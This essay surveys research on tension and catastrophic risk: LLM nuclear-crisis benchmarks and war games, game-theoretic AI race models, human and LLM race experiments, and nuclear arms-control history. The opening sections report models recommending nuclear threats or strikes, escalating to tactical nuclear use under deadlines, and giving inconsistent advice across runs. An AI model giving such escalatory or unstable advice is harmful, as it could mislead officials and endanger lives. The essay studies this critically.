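*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has no winner, which avoids the problem of scoring. It contains 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

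The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the taboo against nuclear use, while Payne thinks the taboo did little to restrain the models he tested.

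Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. A typical game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in the game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%.

The chance per decision would have to be about 9% to reach 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and stories, and from each side's escalation provoking the other.

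The benchmark also tested something close to tension. In some versions, the researchers added a sentence saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise.

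GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and pressure changed its behavior much more in Payne's tournament than in the benchmark. A threat to the state's survival moved it by about four points in the benchmark, while in the tournament a deadline, often combined with such a threat, took it from rarely using tactical nuclear weapons to using them in every game. The benchmark asked for one decision with no later consequences, whereas in the tournament GPT-5.2 could see that it was losing turn after turn and when the loss would become final. Tension may affect models mainly when they also face a looming defeat, which would also fit the worry that a leader who is losing a conventional war will turn to nuclear weapons. Neither study tested this on its own.

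Changing which country the model advised made a bigger difference than adding the alarming sentences. Averaged over all eight models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear option when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical crises. Some of this gap may reflect real doctrine, as a few states do threaten early nuclear use, and the answers often mentioned China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But an American officer who used such a model to guess what North Korea would do might get an exaggerated picture of the danger.

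The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek, one of the two most escalatory models, did this on 42% of the questions. A commander who asked it only once could not tell whether the answer was its usual advice.

Models that were cautious in a crisis did not always support arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Jensen and colleagues found that the answer choices may partly explain these refusals. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which real negotiators also usually want.

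### How much a game can tell

Players in a war game know that nobody will die, which could make them more reckless than real leaders. Pauly's experts were restrained anyway, so a lack of consequences does not automatically lead to nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery's explanation is that restraint depends partly on players feeling the weight of their decisions.

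Language models may not feel fear at all. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models can discuss nuclear war without it. A leader who believes war is near becomes more suspicious but also more afraid of causing it. If Payne is right, a model may receive the same alarming information without the fear, and its advice would then be most misleading in the worst crises.

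Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models shows how models behave but almost nothing about how people would. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more hopefully that models can help people think about escalation and bargaining. Payne answers that researchers should first check where the models' reasoning matches that of people.

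Few studies have compared people with AI models on nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and others that compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts', but the game had no nuclear options. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, so a New York Post headline went beyond Payne's evidence when it called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers nonetheless describes the headline as accurate.

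The wording of a prompt can also change the result, as Jensen and colleagues' added sentences did for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. It suggests that a language's cultural associations in the training data can strengthen restraint. These effects make it hard to say what a model is really inclined to do. Rivera and colleagues answer that military users will also give their models goals and historical background, so a sensitivity to prompts would carry over into real use. Officers who expect war will probably write more alarming prompts than officers who do not, which would be one way for tension to affect the models' advice.

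The last objection is that no government has put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but models already advise strategists and shape their discussions. How dangerous that is depends on whether people follow the advice. None of these experiments put a person in a simulated nuclear crisis with a model as adviser, and Jensen and colleagues list such studies among those that should come next.

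Panda and Reddie think models escalate partly because of the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials are often more doubtful in private, but those conversations rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about how to end a war or accept a defeat, to help leaders as well as models. They hope future models will learn from their article too.

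## Models and experiments on races to build dangerous technology

The war games and simulations in the last section begin when the dangerous weapons exist. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study how rivals respond to each other, have examined an earlier stage, when rivals are still building a dangerous technology and must decide how much effort to put into safety. Their models can represent hostility as a number, so researchers can vary it while keeping everything else the same.

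### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for races to build a very powerful AI, but it also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever builds them first.

The model has n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

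In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with caution. If μ is 0.5, the strongest possible team is only half a point ahead of the weakest, so a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any team that keeps all of its own. If μ is 2, a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions, half of the widest possible gap.

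Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This could happen because a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. The teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount d.

Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains d × se/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the chance of a disaster, at a cost of d/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

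se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is smaller.

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If every team were more careful than this, the winner's technology would be more likely to work, so winning would be worth more and each team would be tempted to cut corners. If every team were more reckless, the winner's technology would be too likely to fail for extra speed to be worth the risk.

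### When enmity raises the risk

For two teams and μ = 0.5, the formula gives a disaster risk of 75% at an enmity of 1, 50% at 0.5 and zero at 0.25. If μ is 2, the risk is zero at every level of enmity. Hostility between two teams therefore seems to matter only where a team can gain much of the lead by cutting safety. Adding teams can also raise the risk, which is 60% with five teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

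That conclusion depends on nobody knowing anything about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
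| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 13% | 12% |

Enmity matters even at μ = 2 when teams know their own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks when the other team is close behind, and its safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Real developers know at least a little about themselves and their rivals, so the last two columns are probably the better guide.

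The table also suggests that a small improvement in relations may achieve little. In the no-information race with μ = 0.5, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.75 cuts the risk only from 75% to 67%, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 eliminates the risk. At μ = 2 the gains are spread much more evenly. So whether a small improvement in relations between bitter enemies would help depends on how much speed they can gain by being careless, which nobody has measured for AI.

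Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". But enmity in the model isn't the same as tension, the belief that war may be near. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high for two reasons. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may give its owner so much power that losing would be dangerous whoever won. Even bitter enemies would take few risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm.

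Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of existing rivalry is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and would presumably have accepted less risk if the competitor had been Britain. That is plausible, but the paper also cites evidence that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, which fear of the enemy can't explain.

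If much of the enmity comes from the value of the prize, rivals could lower the enmity without becoming friendlier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give part of its winnings to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and the firms regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. In the no-information race with μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 60%. Firms also gain more from such a promise when the race is more dangerous. Enforcement is the weak point, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

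### Luck, secrecy and closely matched rivals

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one state's score is ahead of the other's by k, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is what they call decisiveness. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. If m is 60, the same lead makes victory almost certain.

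More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. If this pattern is general, enmity does the most damage near the end of a race.

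Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, but states that learn they are close may both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They add that the danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each side then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

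Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They conclude that proof of real capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race. But by their own figures, the United States went on to build over 1,000 by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, which counts against this conclusion. They also picked one case to illustrate each combination of secrecy and closeness, so the cases show that the mechanism can describe history but don't test it.

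Hostility may make states take more risks only above a certain threshold. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile state that is behind in a race doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile one that is fairly capable gambles on it sooner.

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side decides only once. In a longer race, rivals can watch each other and respond, so information can help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets too far ahead of the safety research, both are exposed to a disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race forever, and when it is high enough, they don't. At levels in between, either outcome can last. Firms find it harder to hold back together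 if they can hide their latest systems from each other for a while. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't see clearly whether their rivals have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

The firms in these last two models have no special dislike of each other, so a dangerous race doesn't need hostility between states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on everyone, and the contest for the prize, and only the contest resembles hostility. Tension could still make restraint harder by making states more secretive. A government that expects war is unlikely to let its rival inspect its most advanced systems, so the rival can't tell whether that government has slowed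 down.

### Whether fear of disaster can stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous disaster may not deter rivals if it would hit all of them equally. Tan, a finance researcher, first posted the model in December 2025. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability p. If it isn't safe, both states lose D.

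A state that deploys first expects a payoff of pV − (1 − p)D − I, and a state that lets its rival go first expects −(1 − p)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so the difference between them is pV − I. Each state therefore prefers to go first when pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I = 1, p = 0.8 and D = 100. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose. If D were 1,000, the top of the range would rise to about 251 and the bottom would stay at 1.25.

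Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently from his AI race. If a state and its enemy both hold back their missiles, they avoid disaster, so the worse a war would be, the stronger their reason to wait. In the AI race, a state that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival goes ahead. On this view, the fear that has helped to restrain nuclear powers wouldn't restrain them over AI.

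The result depends heavily on the comparison in Tan's model, where a state weighs deploying now against its rival deploying equally unsafe technology now. The model leaves out the possibility that both might wait, although Tan assumes that safety improves with time. He replies that in a race already under way, each side should expect the other to continue. That may be true of some races, but it assumes that neither side will hold back, and whether they could is the point in dispute. He also cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first.

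Tan's version with unequal beliefs is more relevant to hostile states. Suppose a state thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. With D still at 100, going first now has an extra benefit of 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. The state would deploy a system that was worth nothing to it to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A larger potential disaster would now give it more reason to go first. Hostile governments seldom trust each other's caution, so tension could speed up a race even if neither side wanted the prize very much. Tan doesn't test whether tension has this effect on beliefs.

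Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion in a paper from May. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for complete safety. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI costs C. For two evenly matched states, where one that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, their formulas give these thresholds:

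| Winner's advantage (W) | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

At W = 1, a state that values victory at 1 and a loss of control at −2 would keep to a mutual pause out of self-interest, but it would race if it expected its rival to race. For any C between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects of the other. Tension probably matters most in this range, because it could push two states that both prefer a pause into a race. Fear of disaster restrains these states, but not Tan's, because here a state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely.

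Hostility also affects W, and in the table a fall in W from 1 to 0.7 halves the fear of disaster that a mutual pause requires. But Roussel and colleagues combine hostility with the military value of the technology in W, so the model can't isolate the effect of better relations. The pause is also temporary, and one of the states still wins the race in the end, safely. A permanent ban would remove that prize, so the thresholds don't apply to it. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though anyone can check the algebra. The contest between the United States and China has more players and many more decisions than any of these models.

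### An experimental race between people

The models assume that players calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how real people behave. They paired online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a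 setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, and earns 99 points on average.

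Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe equally often. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't. The researchers added the 10% group after registering the hypotheses.

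People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, for a player who was level and had just played Safe, the rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe reply about 1.8 times. This result was stable across the different analyses. It fits the idea that carelessness spreads because each side is responding to the other.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That association was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns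 by exploring the data and warn against reading them as causal.

The experiment varied only the size of the possible setback. Every pair raced under the same rules for the same prize, so the results don't show the effect of tension, or even of competition. The players were strangers with no reason to dislike or fear each other, and a setback hurt only the winner, while in the models of Armstrong and Tan a disaster hurts everyone. A more relevant test would vary enmity directly, by changing how much the loser receives, or would tell some players that their rival was likely to attack them.

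### The same race between language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the race with large language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

A model can match the human average and still play differently from people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. People and Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mainly to their rival's last move, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although Armstrong and colleagues would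 usually expect it to. The test was small, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

Some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked a small one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with neutral letters changed some of its choices, though the game was the same. These results limit what any such simulation can show about strategy.

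Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that its company's leader was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. As in the nuclear simulations, a model's advice could therefore depend on how an official had worded the prompt. Pham and colleagues also wrote prompts in which the leader believes that firms do well only at each other's expense. Those prompts are the closest either experiment comes to hostility, but the paper gives no results for them.

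## What nuclear rivals agreed on, and how far the lessons carry to AI

Race models reduce hostility to a number, but nuclear history includes cases where governments had to choose between beating a rival and limiting a danger they shared. Relations between the rivals in these cases ranged from friendly to terrible.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen.

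Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the energy that fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, since the burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Even on generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the loss was always larger. The two were closest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the loss was still about 1.6 times the gain, and no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

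Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of such a fire had been more than about three in a million. He said he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that preference corresponds to an enmity below 1. Bethe later objected that nobody had calculated such a probability, so Compton's threshold may have been a principle he put into numbers afterwards.

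The wartime project did check, which counts against the idea that a race always crowds out caution. But the calculation gave the answer the project's participants wanted, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted a different one. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the calculation. Such checks can fail, as when an American hydrogen bomb yielded about 15 megatons in 1954 instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

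### The plan to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international agency. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how the offer came about and why it failed. The first version of the offer, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, came largely from consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. The agency's plants would be spread among countries so that no state would gain much by seizing those on its territory. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied more on openness and cooperation than on quick punishment.

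Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, with all atomic bombs destroyed within three months and each state punishing its own violators. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan with ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it.

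Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the order of the steps was unfair. He said Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Reversing the order would have been just as unfair to Washington. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb, and between 1945 and 1949 some American generals and columnists openly called for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think good information about the Soviet programme could have triggered one.

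Much of the negotiation was about the veto, which hardly mattered because the only serious penalty for breaking the treaty would be war, and no veto could stop the other states from fighting. Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was vital that he left himself little room to compromise.

Relations worsened throughout. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, reduced American trust. Zaidi and Dafoe have no doubt that this made agreement harder, but they think the plan would have failed anyway, because Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They think some changes might have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death or equal strength on both sides, but only one of these changes, fewer conflicts of interest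 in Europe and Asia, is close to lower tension. They warn that this is a single case and that they relied mostly on American sources, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions.

### What the rivals did agree on

Later agreements required less. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The record of the next 26 years supports this view.

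| Agreement | Relations at the time | How each side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Wartime alliance breaking up | Inspectors and an international owner | Never adopted |
| Hotline, June 1963 | Eight months after the Cuban crisis | Nothing to check | Still running |
| Partial test ban, August 1963 | Improving after the crisis | Detectors outside the other's territory | Testing moved underground |
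| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Strained by the Vietnam War | Inspectors in states without the bomb | Nearly every state joined |
| Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | Improving | No inspections | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Missile limits, May 1972 | Improving, despite Vietnam | Satellites | Launchers capped, warheads multiplied |

In October 1962 one of Khrushchev's most important messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The hotline, at first a teleprinter link, removed that delay and required neither side to reveal or give up anything. The test ban was harder to agree on. Negotiators had been stuck since 1958 on how many inspections would be needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, with Washington asking for seven a year and Moscow offering three. In 1963 the two sides banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which were easy to detect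 from abroad.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree on a test ban, but it did not settle their argument over inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union later held more than a thousand tests underground, which the 1963 ban still allowed. China was close to testing its first bomb and refused to join. Pan's history of American nuclear diplomacy with China quotes Beijing in 1964 calling the ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world".

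Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. Washington and Moscow were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, but they could agree on the treaty because it mainly restricted other countries. Moscow particularly wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that such a treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

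In August 1968, seven weeks after the signing, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. In response, the US Senate put off its vote on the treaty until the next year, and President Johnson called off talks on limiting missiles, which did not begin until November 1969. Those talks led to two agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. One limited missile defences and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Brezhnev went ahead with the meeting even though Nixon had mined the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, less than three weeks before.

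The 1972 agreements limited launchers because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile. *Cold War to Code War*, an essay by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, presents the agreements as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on existential questions. That is fair, though both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads afterwards. In the foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, an American politician wrote that the future of the world might well depend on the next round of talks. Those talks produced a second treaty in 1979. The Senate never approved it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both sides largely kept to its limits for several years.

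Inspectors first entered American and Soviet missile bases under a 1987 treaty, when relations were warming quickly. New START, which expired this year, continued the practice. Hostility therefore seems to have delayed agreements and limited them to what a state could check from a distance, more than it prevented them.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what rivals could agree on when relations were fairly good but nobody could check compliance. Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his advisers thought such weapons had little military use. The convention banned their development and production but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

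The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it in 1972, but within about two years it began secretly expanding its own programme on a large scale, disguising much of the work as civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the work, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had happened.

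Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. That mistrust could survive a friendly summit because there were no inspections to correct it. But generals and institute staff also had careers to protect, and they might have kept the programme going even if they had trusted the Americans. For AI, the case is a warning about promises that cover research in ordinary-looking laboratories.

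### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals can also make each other safer without a treaty. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from detonating a weapon. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in the early 1960s. It had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, since an unauthorised launch could start a war. American officials explained the idea to the Soviet Union in general terms, when hostility between the two countries was near its peak.

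In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States has shared nuclear safety technology so unevenly with its rivals. He compares American efforts to help the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with efforts to help China. The usual explanations are political, such as the risk of being seen to help an enemy. Ding adds another, the complexity of the technology. If a safety device is simple, the helper can describe the principle and the other side can build its own version. The early locks on nuclear weapons came close to this, because Soviet engineers mainly needed to know that such a lock was possible and useful.

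Later locks sat deep inside the warhead and worked together with its other parts. To help a rival with such a lock, engineers have to discuss how that warhead works, so one side must reveal something about its own designs or learn about the other's. This takes long contact between specialists and a good deal of trust.

Three cases fit the argument:

| Recipient | Relations with Washington | What the help required | Result |
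|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Hostile | Describing a principle | Shared |
| Russia, 1990s | Much improved | Close work between laboratories | Shared widely |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Mixed | Close work on warheads | Warhead safety refused, protection of nuclear material shared |

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Chinese specialists asked a former head of the laboratory for the locks in the 1980s, but he could not persuade the American government to provide them. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. They thought China might by then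 have obtained help with the locks from Russia.

The reasons Hecker gives for the refusals have little to do with complexity. Officials feared espionage and suspected China of helping the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. He also points out that the Russians were the Americans' equals, while China was behind and would learn more from any exchange. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of trust, complexity and the size of the gap. But they are evidence against the simple view that more hostility means less help, because Washington shared the locks with its worst enemy and withheld them from a state it was on better terms with.

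If Ding's argument applies to AI, rivals could exchange principles, test methods and accident reports even while relations are bad. Sharing a technique that works only inside a particular model would be harder, since the side sharing it might have to reveal how the model was built. Some safety methods also make a product better, so sharing them could strengthen a rival's AI. Training chatbots on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and made them far more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises this worry and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical help and work on risk management and incident reporting.

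### The United States and China since 1994

In October 1994 Hecker led a team from Los Alamos to the laboratory in Mianyang that designs China's nuclear weapons. The laboratory carried out a nuclear test during the visit, as he learned much later. He had hoped for broad cooperation between scientists, but the State Department limited the work to stopping the spread of weapons and protecting nuclear material. By June 1998 the two sides were demonstrating in Beijing how to guard and account for such material.

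A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox then concluded that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. Its report and the press coverage that followed in 1999 ended the programme. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised against giving up scientific contacts. Washington discouraged them anyway, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories.

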